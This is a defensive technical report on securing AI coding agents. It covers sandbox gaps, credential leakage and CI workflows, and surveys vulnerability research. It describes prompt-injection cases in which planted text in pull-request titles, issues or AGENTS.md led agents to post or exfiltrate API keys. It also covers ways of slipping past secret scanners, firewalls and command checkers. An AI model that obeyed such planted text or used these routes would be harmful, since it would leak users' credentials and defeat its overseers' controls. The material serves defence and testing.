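### Covering every tool

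A sandbox that covers only shell commands doesn't restrict the agent's other tools. Claude Code's file tools, hooks and local MCP servers all run outside its sandbox, as Antigravity's file search did in Secure Mode. This gap is easy to miss because the settings sound as if they cover every tool. For example, the sandbox's list of permitted sites doesn't apply to Claude Code's web-fetching tool, which follows separate permission rules.

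VS Code divides its controls similarly. A sandbox setting limits which files and network connections terminal commands can use (VS Code, *Manage approvals and permissions*), while separate network controls apply to the tools that fetch pages and operate a browser (VS Code, *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*). Zed's default sandbox, by contrast, covers both its terminal tool and its fetch tool.

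Exceptions to the sandbox create further security holes. In Cursor, commands on the allowlist run outside the sandbox, so a user who adds `npm test` to avoid a prompt also gives the project's tests full access to the machine. In Codex, commands on a built-in list of safe commands skipped both the sandbox and the approval prompt, and Pillar Security showed that an attacker could use one of them to run code. A harness should treat approval and sandboxing as separate decisions, so that a command can run without a prompt but still inside the sandbox.

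Some tools need to run outside the sandbox, but exempting them can allow more than it appears to. Claude Code users can exempt `docker compose`, which starts containers described in a project file. Anthropic warns that the agent can write that file and then run it outside the sandbox. If a tool needs access to only one more folder or site, permitting that folder or site is safer than exempting the tool.

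A user can cover everything by putting the whole agent inside the boundary. Anthropic offers a program that runs Claude Code, including its MCP servers and hooks, under the same kind of limits as a sandboxed command. The user has to configure it carefully. For example, Claude Code needs to write to its own settings folder, and unless the user protects the sensitive files there, an attacker's code can add a hook that runs without limits in the next ordinary session. On Linux, the program also identifies the files to protect only at startup, so it misses the hooks of a repository that the agent clones later.

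### When the model chose the boundary

Even a correctly enforced sandbox can allow writes to the wrong folder. The model chooses the working directory for Codex's shell tool, which is useful because a command may need to run in a subfolder. But in versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, Codex could also treat that directory as the sandbox's writable area, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*. If an attacker got the model to name the developer's home folder, the operating system would allow writes anywhere in it.

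In simplified form, the flaw and its repair look like this:

```python
# Flawed: the model's folder also sets the limit
run_sandboxed(call.command, cwd=call.folder, writable=call.folder)

# Repaired: the limit comes from the user's session
run_sandboxed(call.command, cwd=call.folder, writable=session.start_folder)
```

OpenAI fixed the flaw, which has a severity score of 8.6, in version 0.39.0. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) dates the advisory to 19 September 2025. The new version resolves the canonical path and bases the limit on the folder where the user started the session. The flaw didn't affect the network block, but an attacker could have bypassed the block by writing to a shell start-up file, which runs outside the sandbox.

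A model sometimes has a good reason to ask for wider limits. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the model can use the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter to ask to retry it outside the sandbox. Unlike in OpenClaude, the user or the reviewing classifier normally decides whether to allow this, depending on the mode. But a user's rule that allows `curl` also allows it to run outside the sandbox without a prompt. If the user has turned permission checks off, requests to leave the sandbox also go through without a prompt. Users can disable these retries with a setting.

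A repository shouldn't be able to widen the limits either. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings could turn unsandboxed retries back on after the user had disabled them. Cursor combines the writable folders listed in the user's and the repository's settings, so a repository can add folders. Cursor protects the settings files from sandboxed commands, which stops the agent from widening its own limits, but the repository's author can still widen them.

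### Keeping credentials out of reach

When a program starts another program, the new process normally receives a copy of all its environment variables. Developers often keep access tokens in these variables, so a harness that starts a command without removing them passes the tokens on. Two harmless lines show this:

```
export API_TOKEN="example"
python3 -c "import os; print(os.environ['API_TOKEN'])"
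```

The second line prints "example", even though nobody explicitly passed the token to Python. Wiz's test server received the developer's cloud credentials from Amazon Q in the same way. Restricting file access doesn't prevent this, because the token is already in the process's memory.

The simplest fix is to give each command only the environment variables it needs, such as the user's language and the folders to search for programs. Claude Code can instead remove the variables that the user names. This causes fewer failures, but any token the user forgets to name stays available.

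Some commands, such as those that download from a private registry, need a credential. Claude Code can mask the credential by giving the command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real token when the command sends a request to a permitted site. If an attacker's code sends the credential variable anywhere else, the attacker gets only the placeholder. The proxy has to decrypt the command's traffic to make this replacement, and the decryption feature is still experimental.

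Masking a token prevents an attacker from stealing it but not from misusing it. Code inside the sandbox can still send requests to the permitted site, and the proxy will add the real token to them. If the token can delete repositories, so can the attacker's code. Limiting the token's permissions therefore matters as much as hiding it. A token that can only read one repository and expires after an hour gives an attacker much less access than a permanent key to the whole account.

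Hosted agents can keep more of their credentials out of the agent's reach. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while a set-up script installs the project's dependencies, then removes them before the agent starts work. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a separate proxy holds the user's GitHub token, and the session gets a credential with narrower rights. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for such designs: "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated". Automated build systems need the same care with tokens, and often no user is present to notice a mistake.

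### One flaw under four sets of limits

Suppose Ana's agent has a search tool with a flaw like Antigravity's, and planted text leads the agent to run an attacker's script through it. The script tries to read Ana's cloud key, send it to the attacker's server, add a line to her shell start-up file and change the project's source code. The table applies when the limits cover the search tool and the file rules are the usual defaults.

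| What the script tries | No sandbox | File limits only | File and network limits | Disposable machine without credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the cloud key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Finds no key |
| Contact the attacker's server | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails, though a permitted site may offer another route | Depends on the machine's network rules |
| Change Ana's start-up file | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Changes only a file on the machine, which she later deletes |
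| Change the source code | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Changes a copy, which reaches the project if she accepts it |

With only file limits, the script can't persist in Ana's start-up file, but it can still steal the key. Adding network limits stops the script from sending the key out itself. But the script can still print the key, and the harness will then add the output to the conversation. Planted text could then persuade the model to put the key into a web address and open it with a web-fetching tool that runs outside the sandbox, which would leak the key. Ana can prevent this by making the key unreadable to the sandboxed script.

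On the disposable machine, the project itself is the main thing left to steal. Docker Sandboxes, which runs agents in small virtual machines, blocks web traffic unless a rule permits it, according to Docker's *Policies*. Its "Balanced" policy permits common code hosts, so a team with secret source code may want to permit fewer sites. The machine also has to contain as little else worth stealing as possible. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container with its own sandbox turned off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

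A container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw may let an attacker escape to the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it is more strongly isolated from the host. Neither protects Ana from the risk in the last row of the table, so she has to read the changes before she runs the code on her own machine.

### What sandboxes cost

Sandboxed agents interrupt users less often. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced approval prompts by 84 per cent in its internal use. According to Haugland, Cursor found that sandboxed agents stopped 40 per cent less often than unsandboxed ones. Both figures come from vendors, and they can't show which sandbox is better because they measure different things for different users. Neither figure measures how many attacks the sandboxes stopped.

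Sandboxing also breaks some ordinary work. In Claude Code's sandbox, Docker doesn't work, and the JavaScript test runner Jest can hang because of a helper program that watches files. Most database programs can't connect even to a permitted server, because they ignore the proxy settings. On macOS, git can't download over SSH. A package installation fails if its registry isn't permitted, and it may fail halfway through if a package fetches a file from another server that isn't permitted.

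An agent may not understand why the sandbox blocked its command. Cursor's developers noticed that agents kept repeating blocked commands without asking for more access. They changed the harness to show which limit had caused the failure and sometimes to suggest asking for permission, and the agents then recovered much better. A specific error such as "the sandbox blocked a connection to registry.npmjs.org" also lets the user consider allowing just that site, whereas a user who sees only "connection failed" may turn off the whole sandbox.

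Many developers work without a sandbox. In February 2026, Haugland reported that a third of requests on supported platforms ran in Cursor's sandbox. Haugland doesn't explain why the rest didn't, so some of those users may have preferred to approve each command. Wiesen writes that before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users there had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or let everything run without limits. A sandbox that breaks the project's build leaves users with the same choice, so designers should test it with real builds before making it the default.

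### Separating untrusted text from the choice of actions

A sandbox does not stop an agent from misusing access that its task requires. If the agent is allowed to post comments on GitHub, instructions planted in text it reads may lead it to post a secret there. Some designs address this by preventing untrusted text from influencing which actions the agent takes.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser, Creţu and colleagues (2025) collected six such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. In the strictest pattern, the model only chooses from a fixed set of actions and never sees their results. In another, it writes its plan before it reads anything untrusted, and nothing it reads afterwards can add steps to the plan. Each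 pattern gives up some flexibility for protection that doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues (2025) present in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, develops this idea furthest. One model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, but has no tools. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest bug report in a file called `notes.txt`. The first model might write:

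```python
report = get_bug_report("latest")
summary = reader_model("Summarise this report", report)
write_file("notes.txt", summary)
```

The bug report may contain an instruction to upload a password file, but the program has no upload step and the reading model can't add one. The attacker can still make the summary false, so CaMeL also records where each value came from, and ordinary software checks a policy before every tool call. For instance, a policy could forbid writing a stranger's text to an execution-sensitive file.

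Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks such as handling email and bank payments. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. The guarantee covers the flows that the policies describe, so somebody has to write good policies. Users may also tire of questions about cases that a policy can't settle.

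The loss would probably be larger for a coding agent. When a test fails, the agent has to read the error message to decide what to do next, and that message may contain a stranger's text. A program written in advance can't anticipate every error. Separation also can't make generated code safe. If the reading model proposes a repair based on a hostile bug report, the program may correctly write the repair to a source file and run the tests. The tests will run any code the attacker got into the repair.

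*Authority Is Not a String*, the 2026 proposal to fix an agent's permissions before it reads the project, applies the same idea more loosely. It suits debugging better than a fixed program because the model can still change its plan after reading an error message. It also leaves more room for attack, because planted text can still steer the agent among the actions the task permits.

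## Running coding agents in automated build pipelines

Many projects also run coding agents on a server, with nobody watching. Software teams use continuous integration (CI), in which a server builds and tests a project whenever somebody changes it. GitHub's service for this is GitHub Actions. Each workflow file in a project specifies an event, such as a new issue, and the jobs to run when it happens. Each job runs on a runner, usually a virtual machine that GitHub creates for the job and then deletes.

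An agent is easy to add to such a job. Anthropic publishes a ready-made component, Claude Code Action, which teams use to sort and label issues and review pull requests, according to The Hacker News (2026). An agent can also read the log of a failed build and propose a fix.

### How a runner differs from a developer's machine

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue or a pull request on a public repository, and that event can start the agent. An attacker can therefore choose when the agent runs and try again with different wording. On a developer's machine, the attacker has to wait until the developer asks the agent to read the planted text.

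An agent on a runner works in unattended mode, also called headless mode, with nobody there to answer questions. Claude Code's trust dialog never appears in this mode because there is no terminal to show it in, according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026). The harness has to proceed or stop without a person's approval.

Running an agent on a disposable runner protects the developer's laptop, but the runner often holds valuable credentials, such as deployment keys, signing certificates or cloud tokens. A release job can also publish new versions of the software. When an agent prints a key in a developer's terminal, only the developer sees it, but an agent in a pipeline may post its output publicly, for example in a comment on a public issue. An attacker can then read a stolen key there without needing a server to receive it.

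In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University showed how to steal credentials from three AI agents that run on GitHub, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. Guan put instructions in the title of a pull request, and Anthropic's security-review agent posted its API key and GitHub token in a comment, as if they were review findings. Google's agent posted its API key in an issue comment after a similar attack. For GitHub's Copilot agent, Guan hid the instructions in a part of an issue that GitHub doesn't display, but the attack still required a person to assign the issue to Copilot.

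### Who can start the agent

A workflow can limit who starts the agent, but the harness has to enforce that limit correctly in every mode. Claude Code Action had a "tag mode", which checked with GitHub whether the account behind an event belonged to a person, and an "agent mode", which didn't. According to GMO Flatt Security, where RyotaK found the flaw, an attacker could use it to start workflows with their own text. Anthropic's repository for the action used the same kind of workflow, so an attacker might have been able to add malicious code to the action itself and reach every project that downloads it.

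RyotaK reported the flaw in January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it within four days. Further protections followed in the spring, and version 1.0.94 contains them all. Anthropic scored the issues at 7.8.

Restricting who starts the agent doesn't make the text it reads safe. NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail* describes a flaw in the same action. An outsider could exploit it even if a trusted maintainer started the review. The action downloaded the outsider's version of the project, read the MCP settings in it and approved every server listed there. A pull request containing a malicious settings file could therefore run code on the runner and steal the job's secrets.

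The repaired action takes `.claude/` and `.mcp.json` from the pull request's target branch, which the outsider can't edit. Rapid7 gives 1.0.74 as the fixed version. Tenable, which reported what appears to be the same flaw on 12 February 2026, gives 1.0.78. Version 1.0.94 is later than both, so it is the safer minimum.

### Automatic trust in Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI had a similar flaw in the harness itself. In unattended mode it automatically trusted the workspace and loaded its settings and environment variables, according to the advisory text reproduced by Miggo. Suppose a workflow uses Gemini CLI to review a pull request from a stranger:

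1. The stranger adds a Gemini settings file containing a command.
2. The workflow downloads the stranger's version of the project onto the runner.
3. Gemini CLI starts in that folder and treats it as trusted.
4. It loads the settings, and the command runs.

Novee Security, which reported the flaw, said the command ran before the agent's sandbox had started (The Hacker News, 2026). As in other settings attacks, the model was not involved, so the flaw was in the harness.

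Google's developers had to handle the lack of a user on a runner, where a harness that waits for someone to confirm that a folder is safe will wait forever. But the harness can treat a missing answer as a refusal and ignore the project's settings unless the workflow's owner has marked the folder as safe in advance, somewhere a pull request can't change. Google published its fix on 24 April 2026 and warned that the new handling of trust might affect existing workflows. The fixed stable version is 0.39.1.

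OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) gives the advisory a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. According to its severity vector, the attack is easy to carry out over a network and requires no privileges or user action. The advisory had no CVE number at first, but Corgea's *Gemini CLI* now lists it as CVE-2026-12537.

The same advisory covers a second fault, in Gemini CLI's list of permitted tools. Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee, attacked Google's own Gemini CLI repository using the configuration that Google recommended for workflows that handle untrusted text. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that the harness did not enforce a restriction the operator had set. This attack did require the model to follow planted text, but the restriction was meant to limit the damage in that case.

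Pillar Security also found a way to take over the repository, according to Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE*. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* summarises an attack that began with a public issue and combined the faulty tool list with an exposed credentials file. The attack ended with Editor access to a Google Cloud project, which allows changes to most of what the project contains. The file came from a system that lets a job prove its identity to a cloud service instead of storing a permanent key. This is normally safer, but an attacker who controls the agent during the job can use the credentials until they expire.

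### Secrets that remain in the parent process

To protect its secrets, Gemini CLI removed them from the environment of the commands it ran. According to Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, this failed because the harness still had the secrets in its own environment, and Linux exposes information about running processes through a folder called `/proc`. A command could look up the process that had started it and read the secrets there. Guan's attack on Copilot relied on the same weakness.

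Removing secrets from a command's environment is therefore not enough if the command can inspect the harness. A sandbox can hide other processes from the command, or the harness can run commands under a separate user account. Keeping secrets out of the job is safer still.

GitHub had also given Copilot a network firewall and a scanner that looks for secrets in its output. Guan got past the scanner by encoding the stolen text, and Copilot sent it out in an ordinary git push, which the firewall allowed. GitHub at first called the finding a known architectural limitation, but later paid a $500 bounty. In March it published plans to make secrets available only where a workflow needs them and to add a firewall for runners' outgoing connections.

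### Three rounds of repairs in Claude Code

Meged also tested Claude Code Action with its default settings in Anthropic's repository. He found three flaws, the second and third each after Anthropic had fixed the previous one. He presented the full results at the Black Hat conference in August 2026.

The first was in Claude Code's 23 checks for command injection in shell commands. They treated the value of one git option as harmless text, but git treated it as the path of a program to run, so an attacker could use it to run code on the runner. RyotaK had found the same kind of mistake in the read-only commands.

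Anthropic then removed the agent's access to the shell, but Meged extracted secrets using read commands that the harness approved automatically. He told Help Net Security that the harness approves these commands because they only read data, then publishes their output because that is the workflow's default. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they make public anything the commands can read.

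Exploiting the last flaw required no comment on GitHub. The agent could make requests to Hugging Face, where anyone can host AI models and data and see how often each item has been downloaded. SC Media reports that the attack encoded stolen data in requests to a repository the attacker controlled. The attacker could then recover the data from the public download counts. Blocking unknown servers wouldn't have helped, because the agent contacted only a well-known site.

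This last flaw appears to be CVE-2026-54316, since Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) says that exploiting that CVE also requires misusing an outside service. Mynavi News adds that the vendors had fixed all the flaws Novee found before publication.

Microsoft (2026) had separately reported in June that the action could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted GitHub content.

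Meged says that each of Anthropic's repairs closed the reported hole, but also showed him what the harness now blocked, and so where to look next. He thinks paying a bounty for each bypass encourages a vendor to treat the matter as closed while the underlying weakness remains. He recommends that a harness recheck whether to trust something when using it, instead of relying on an earlier label such as "read-only" or "pre-approved".

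Three successive bypasses are good evidence for the first part of this argument, but the recommendation has limits. A second check just before publication would have caught a key in plain text, but Guan's encoded text got past that kind of check. For a job that reads strangers' text, removing its access to secrets is more reliable than inspecting all its output.

### Instructions left for the next run

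Meged's finding in Codex concerned a workflow that looked for duplicate issues in OpenAI's repository. The workflow ran Codex twice in the same workspace, with more privileges the second time. An attacker could plant text in an issue that led the first run to write instructions into `AGENTS.md`, which the second run then loaded as part of its trusted instructions.

Codex's sandbox protects certain files from changes, but this file was writable in the workflow. Mynavi News attributes this to a mistake in the conditions for marking files as read-only. Even if the agent can't change the file, other programs could. NVIDIA notes that a malicious dependency can create or change such a file during a build, and that Codex accepts these files anywhere in its container.

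According to Underhill (2026) in *Black Hat 2026*, OpenAI divided the workflow into isolated jobs and documented `AGENTS.md` as an untrusted input. Those measures protect OpenAI's repository, but Novee's researchers warned that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable. Updating Codex may not be enough, so teams with such workflows should also divide them into isolated jobs.

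### The Cline release

In a real attack in February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version (2.3.0) of the coding agent Cline's npm package, `cline`. Vaughan (2026) says the attackers stole the npm publishing token by planting instructions in an issue title, which Cline's issue-sorting workflow passed to Claude Code Action. *Claude Code Action Hijack* (Vazquez-Elsayed, 2026) also reports that attackers used variants of the malicious-issue attack against Cline's npm publishing pipeline.

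Both accounts describe an attack on Cline's publishing process, but the exact route is less certain. The security researcher Adnan Khan had published a post on 9 February about compromising Cline's releases through its issue-sorting agent, so this route was publicly known that month. That makes Vaughan's account plausible, but it isn't confirmation from Cline. Vaughan also says that thousands of developers used Cline, but that isn't the number who installed the bad version.

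An agent that sorts issues does not need a publishing token. But jobs in one repository often share more than their owners realise, such as stored secrets or a cache of downloaded packages. If a release job uses files from a cache that the sorting job can change, an attacker who controls the sorting agent may be able to run code in the release job. A reviewer therefore has to check what the jobs share as well as each job's permissions.

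### A safer workflow

Suppose Ana's team wants an agent to label new issues in `shop`, now a public project. Strangers have to be able to start this workflow, because its purpose is to process their reports. The team therefore assumes that a stranger may control the agent, and divides the work into two jobs:

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]

jobs:
  read:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
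      issues: read
    outputs:
      label: ${{ steps.agent.outputs.label }}
    steps:
      - id: agent
        run: sort-issue

  write:
    needs: read
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      issues: write
    env:
      GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
      GH_REPO: ${{ github.repository }}
      NUMBER: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
      LABEL: ${{ needs.read.outputs.label }}
    steps:
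      - run: |
          case "$LABEL" in
            bug|question|feature)
              gh issue edit "$NUMBER" --add-label "$LABEL" ;;
            *)
              echo "Unknown label"; exit 1 ;;
          esac
```

Here `sort-issue` stands for a command that runs the agent on the issue's text and records its answer as `label`. GitHub gives each job its own token, and if a job lists any permissions, its token gets only those. The first job can only read issues. The second can change them, but it doesn't run an agent and never receives the stranger's text.

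Each job also gets its own virtual machine, so the agent can't leave a file for the second job to load. Only the label passes between them, and the second job stops if the label isn't one of three accepted values. At worst, the stranger's planted text puts the wrong label on an issue.

The second job receives the label in an environment variable to prevent command injection. If the team had put the `${{ }}` expression for the label directly into the script, GitHub would have inserted the agent's answer before the shell read the script, and the shell could have run part of that answer as a command.

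The first job still needs a key for the model. If `sort-issue` keeps it in an environment variable, an attacker may be able to steal it, as Guan did. The team can keep the key in a proxy that the agent can't inspect, or at least give the job its own key with a low spending limit, so that revoking it doesn't stop other work.

Other tasks need different arrangements:

| Task | Who may start it | What the agent's job gets | What happens next |
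|---|---|---|---|
| Sort issues | Anyone | The issue's text and read-only access | A second job adds a label from a fixed list |
| Review a change | A maintainer, if the change comes from outside | The change, with agent settings from the main branch | A second job posts the review as plain text |
| Repair a build | A maintainer | The code and the error log, without secrets | A second job opens a pull request, and a person reviews it |
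| Publish a release | A maintainer | No agent | The release job runs after a person approves it |

The review can't be limited to a fixed list of words, so it may contain data from the first job. That job should therefore have nothing worth stealing. In a private project, the source code itself may be secret, so the team should also restrict the job's network access.

The event that triggers a GitHub review workflow determines whether the workflow can access secrets when an outsider proposes a change. With `pull_request`, GitHub withholds a public project's secrets if the change comes from an outsider's copy of the repository. With `pull_request_target`, the workflow runs with the main repository's secrets, which is useful for adding labels but dangerous if the job then downloads and runs the outsider's code.

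Repairing a build is the hardest case because the agent has to run the project's code to test the repair. The agent's job should output the repair as a patch, and the second job should apply that patch without building or testing anything. The second job should also reject changes to workflow files, agent settings and instruction files, or send them to a person for separate review. Otherwise, a later run could load what the agent wrote in this one, as in Codex.

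Unlike GitHub's virtual machines, a team's own runner may keep its files after a job, so the next job may have access to whatever the agent left behind. Teams that use their own runners should create a new machine or container for each run, and keep any cache the agent can write to separate from the caches used for releases.

This arrangement is somewhat less convenient, because the agent can't push a fix straight to the main branch and a maintainer has to start some jobs by hand. A small private team whose members all have write access may reasonably accept fewer restrictions, as long as the agent doesn't read issues, web pages or packages from outside.

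Meged suggests that before developers switch a workflow on, they trace everything the agent writes or can influence to any later stage that has different rights. In Ana's workflow, only the label reaches such a stage. A workflow that shares a folder between its jobs is much harder to trace, because every file in the folder might affect what the next job does.

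## Testing the tools and handling vulnerability reports

Most reports of flaws in coding agents cover one product or one weakness, so it is hard to tell how common such flaws are. Since 2025, several researchers have tested many products in the same way and found weaknesses in nearly all of them.

### How common the flaws are

The best-known survey is IDEsaster, for which the security researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months testing AI code editors and assistants. In December 2025 he disclosed more than 30 flaws, 24 of which had CVE numbers, according to The Hacker News (2025). The flaws affected more than 10 products, and every product he tested was vulnerable, according to BeyondMachines' *Researchers report a vulnerability class in AI-Powered development tools dubbed IDEsaster*.

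Marzouk focused on editor features that are older than coding agents. His attacks combined planted text, a file edit the agent could make, and an editor feature that acted on the edited file. For example, a JSON file can include the web address of a schema (a description of the file's expected format), which some editors download automatically. An attacker could have the agent write a secret into that address, and the editor would send it to the attacker's server. A second attack changed an editor setting that specifies a program to run. A third changed the list of workspace folders so that files elsewhere on the machine counted as part of the project.

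The 100 per cent figure means that at least one such attack worked in each product, not that every product had every flaw. The total also counts a weakness more than once if it occurs in several products. BeyondMachines doesn't explain how Marzouk chose the products but calls them market-leading, so they are probably not a random sample. Several of them, including Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro, are built on VS Code and share its features.

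In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter standard to eight widely used agents, counting an attack as complete only if it ran commands or stole files from anywhere on the machine without the user's approval. With default settings, five of the eight agents let an attacker run any command, and four let an attacker steal files. The researchers don't name the agents because the vendors were still handling the reports.

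More than a year later, *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested how eight agents check shell commands. Li gave each command line to the agent's own checker and separately ran it in Bash inside an isolated container. If the checker allowed a line that did something the rules prohibited, Li counted a violation. All eight checkers had violations. In one set of 55 lines, every program was on the approved list of read-only tools, but its options or settings made it write a file or start another program. The checkers allowed between 9 and 47 of these lines. Li reported the flaws to the vendors on 22 November 2026 and is withholding the details of unpatched ones for 90 days. The study excludes closed products whose terms forbid automated testing.

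Settings matter as much as the choice of product. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked 40 agents for ten security mechanisms. Of the 400 combinations, they confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 and absent in 83. They couldn't settle the other 112, a problem that was more common with closed products. About half of the confirmed mechanisms are off by default. They also ran 2,500 trials on six agents, all with the same language model. In the trials that compared approval settings, attacks succeeded 29.2 per cent of the time with auto-approve off and 95.6 per cent with it on.

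*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that malicious skill files led to harmful commands in about 96 per cent of runs with Gemini CLI and 72 to 74 per cent with Qwen Code. Agents are supposed to follow skill files, and the paper presents the results as a warning about automatic approval, so the rates don't apply to a user who reviews each command.

Counts of advisories are a poor measure of risk. Li found 171 advisories about bypassed command approval from July 2025 to October 2026. Of these, 58 concerned ten mainstream agents and 113 concerned OpenClaw, an open-source agent. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) had already collected 470 OpenClaw advisories of all kinds. OpenClaw may have more flaws than its competitors, but researchers may also have examined it more closely. Such counts also omit flaws in the products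 of vendors that don't publish advisories.

### Three ways to find them

Most of these flaws are ordinary software mistakes, so established methods can find them. One is taint analysis, in which security researchers mark values from untrusted sources and follow them through the code to any operation that could do harm. For an agent's tools, this means tracing each parameter to the program that receives its value. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) names two earlier projects, LLMSmith and AgentFuzz, that found such flaws in agent software.

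In a coding agent, every value the model writes is untrusted. For each parameter, a reviewer can note which checks are applied to the value, which program receives it and how that program interprets it. In Antigravity, this would have led a reviewer from the search pattern to fd and its options.

An outsider can do some of this without the source code. Lee and colleagues put a proxy between each agent and its model, recorded the messages and watched how the agent's settings changed. They also found that two agents carried out calls to tools that were turned off, a mistake that a review of parameters alone would miss. The harness had not offered these tools to the model, but planted text could name one, and the harness didn't check the name when the model returned the call.

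A reviewer also has to keep looking after finding the first problem. *AgentXploit* (2026) compared two automated reviews of a tool that checked only the first word of a shell command before running it. OpenAI's Codex noticed the weak check, reported that an attacker could add a second command, and moved on to the next part of the code. A purpose-built analyser found two more attacks, one through an approved program that runs code and one through a nested shell. A developer who blocked only the attack Codex reported could have left the tool open to the other two.

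Static analysis, in which a program searches source code for risky patterns, covers more code but produces many false alarms. Cyera's *From Prompt to Exploit* describes how the company used a language model to filter the results. A Semgrep scan of Gemini CLI produced 6,115 findings. For each one, the model had to read the surrounding code and decide whether an attacker could reach it, whether anything checked the input, and whether the attack would work in practice. This left 12 leads. Cyera's researchers tested these by hand and dropped most of them, in some cases because the attacker would already need very broad access.

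Two real flaws remained, and Google fixed both. Gemini CLI put the name of an extension file into a shell command, so the shell would run a command contained in a specially written file name. The second flaw was in Gemini CLI's command check, which blocked command substitution written as `$(...)` but not the older form with backticks, which does the same thing.

Cyera estimates that the method took 16 hours of focused work instead of 300 to 500, and describes the result as a 99.8 per cent reduction in false positives. However, it doesn't say how many of the 6,103 findings that the model discarded were real flaws. A team using this method can estimate how often the model discards real flaws by adding a few known ones to a copy of the code and checking whether the model keeps them.

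The third method is to take one old weakness and test it on many products. IDEsaster and the studies of symbolic links and git settings all used it. The method takes little work because one test project may serve for every product, and it is useful because vendors often overlook each other's advisories. Li collected 33 working examples from published advisories and tried them on the eight checkers under the same read-only rules. Even the strictest checker allowed 2 of the 33, and two checkers allowed 21. Li also found that Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI shared a flaw because both use the same parsing library, so a developer should test third-party components too.

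### Why a model's refusal proves little

In May 2025, GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested whether instructions planted in GitHub issues could make VS Code's agent do something harmful without asking the user. He planted the instructions, then asked the agent about each issue. One attack used the agent's web-fetching tool, which skipped the approval prompt for trusted sites. VS Code compared the address with a text pattern instead of splitting it into parts, so an address on any site passed if a trusted name appeared later in it. The attack made the agent read a GitHub access token from a local file and send it to Stepankin's server.

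He then got the same result with a built-in browser. It was meant for testing local websites but, like the first tool, opened outside addresses without the user's approval. VS Code now requires approval before either tool opens a new address.

According to GitHub, planted text could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, though Claude Sonnet 4 resisted it best. VS Code had set the models' temperature, which controls how much their answers vary, to zero, so an attack that worked once usually worked again. A tester therefore learns very little from repeating a failed attack word for word.

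Li's results with newer models show that a tester can mistake a model's refusal for a working safety check. Li asked each agent directly to run commands that its checker was known to allow by mistake. The commands took effect in 45 of 46 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna but in only 34 of 46 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In Cline's read-only mode, for instance, they took effect in all four trials with the GPT model but in only one of four with the DeepSeek model, although the harness was the same. In nine of the DeepSeek model's twelve failures, it didn't request a command. In two, it rewrote the command in a form that needed approval. The agent's own checks stopped the original command in only one.

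A safe result that depends on the model may not hold if the vendor changes the model, the user chooses another one, or the attacker rewrites the text. Small tests also can't rule out a dangerous success rate. If 20 differently worded attacks all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

The harness is easier to test without a real model. A tester can replace the model with a few lines of code that always request the same action:

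```python
class FakeModel:
    def reply(self, conversation):
        return {"tool": "write_file",
                "parameters": {"path": "../outside/marker.txt",
                               "text": "test"}}
```

If the harness stops this call, the protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Li used fixed replies of this kind with four of the agents. Tests with real models are still useful for the separate question of how easily planted text misleads them.

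### A test plan for a file tool and a command tool

Suppose a developer is testing a tool that writes files. On a disposable machine, she creates a project folder `shop`, a neighbouring folder `shop-private`, and a folder `outside` containing the file `marker.txt`. A fake model sends one tool call at a time. She checks the files while the approval prompt is open and again after she refuses the call, because some harnesses have changed the file before the user answered.

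| Path in the call | Expected result | After a repair, also test |
|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` | The harness writes the file without asking | The same file by its absolute path |
| `../outside/marker.txt` | It asks and shows the real path | `../shop-private/notes.txt` |
| `link.txt`, a link to the marker file | It asks and shows where the link leads | A link to a missing file, and a linked folder |
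| `.vscode/settings.json`, which doesn't exist yet | It asks before creating the file | Editing, moving and deleting it, and the spelling `.VSCode/Settings.json` |
| `AGENTS.md` | It asks | The same file name in a subfolder |
| Any path, with the tool turned off | It refuses the call | Every other tool that can be turned off |

A tool that reads files needs similar tests. Lee and colleagues tried reading and writing files inside and outside the workspace, using absolute paths, relative paths and links. Six of the seven agents that had file tools mishandled links leading out of the workspace.

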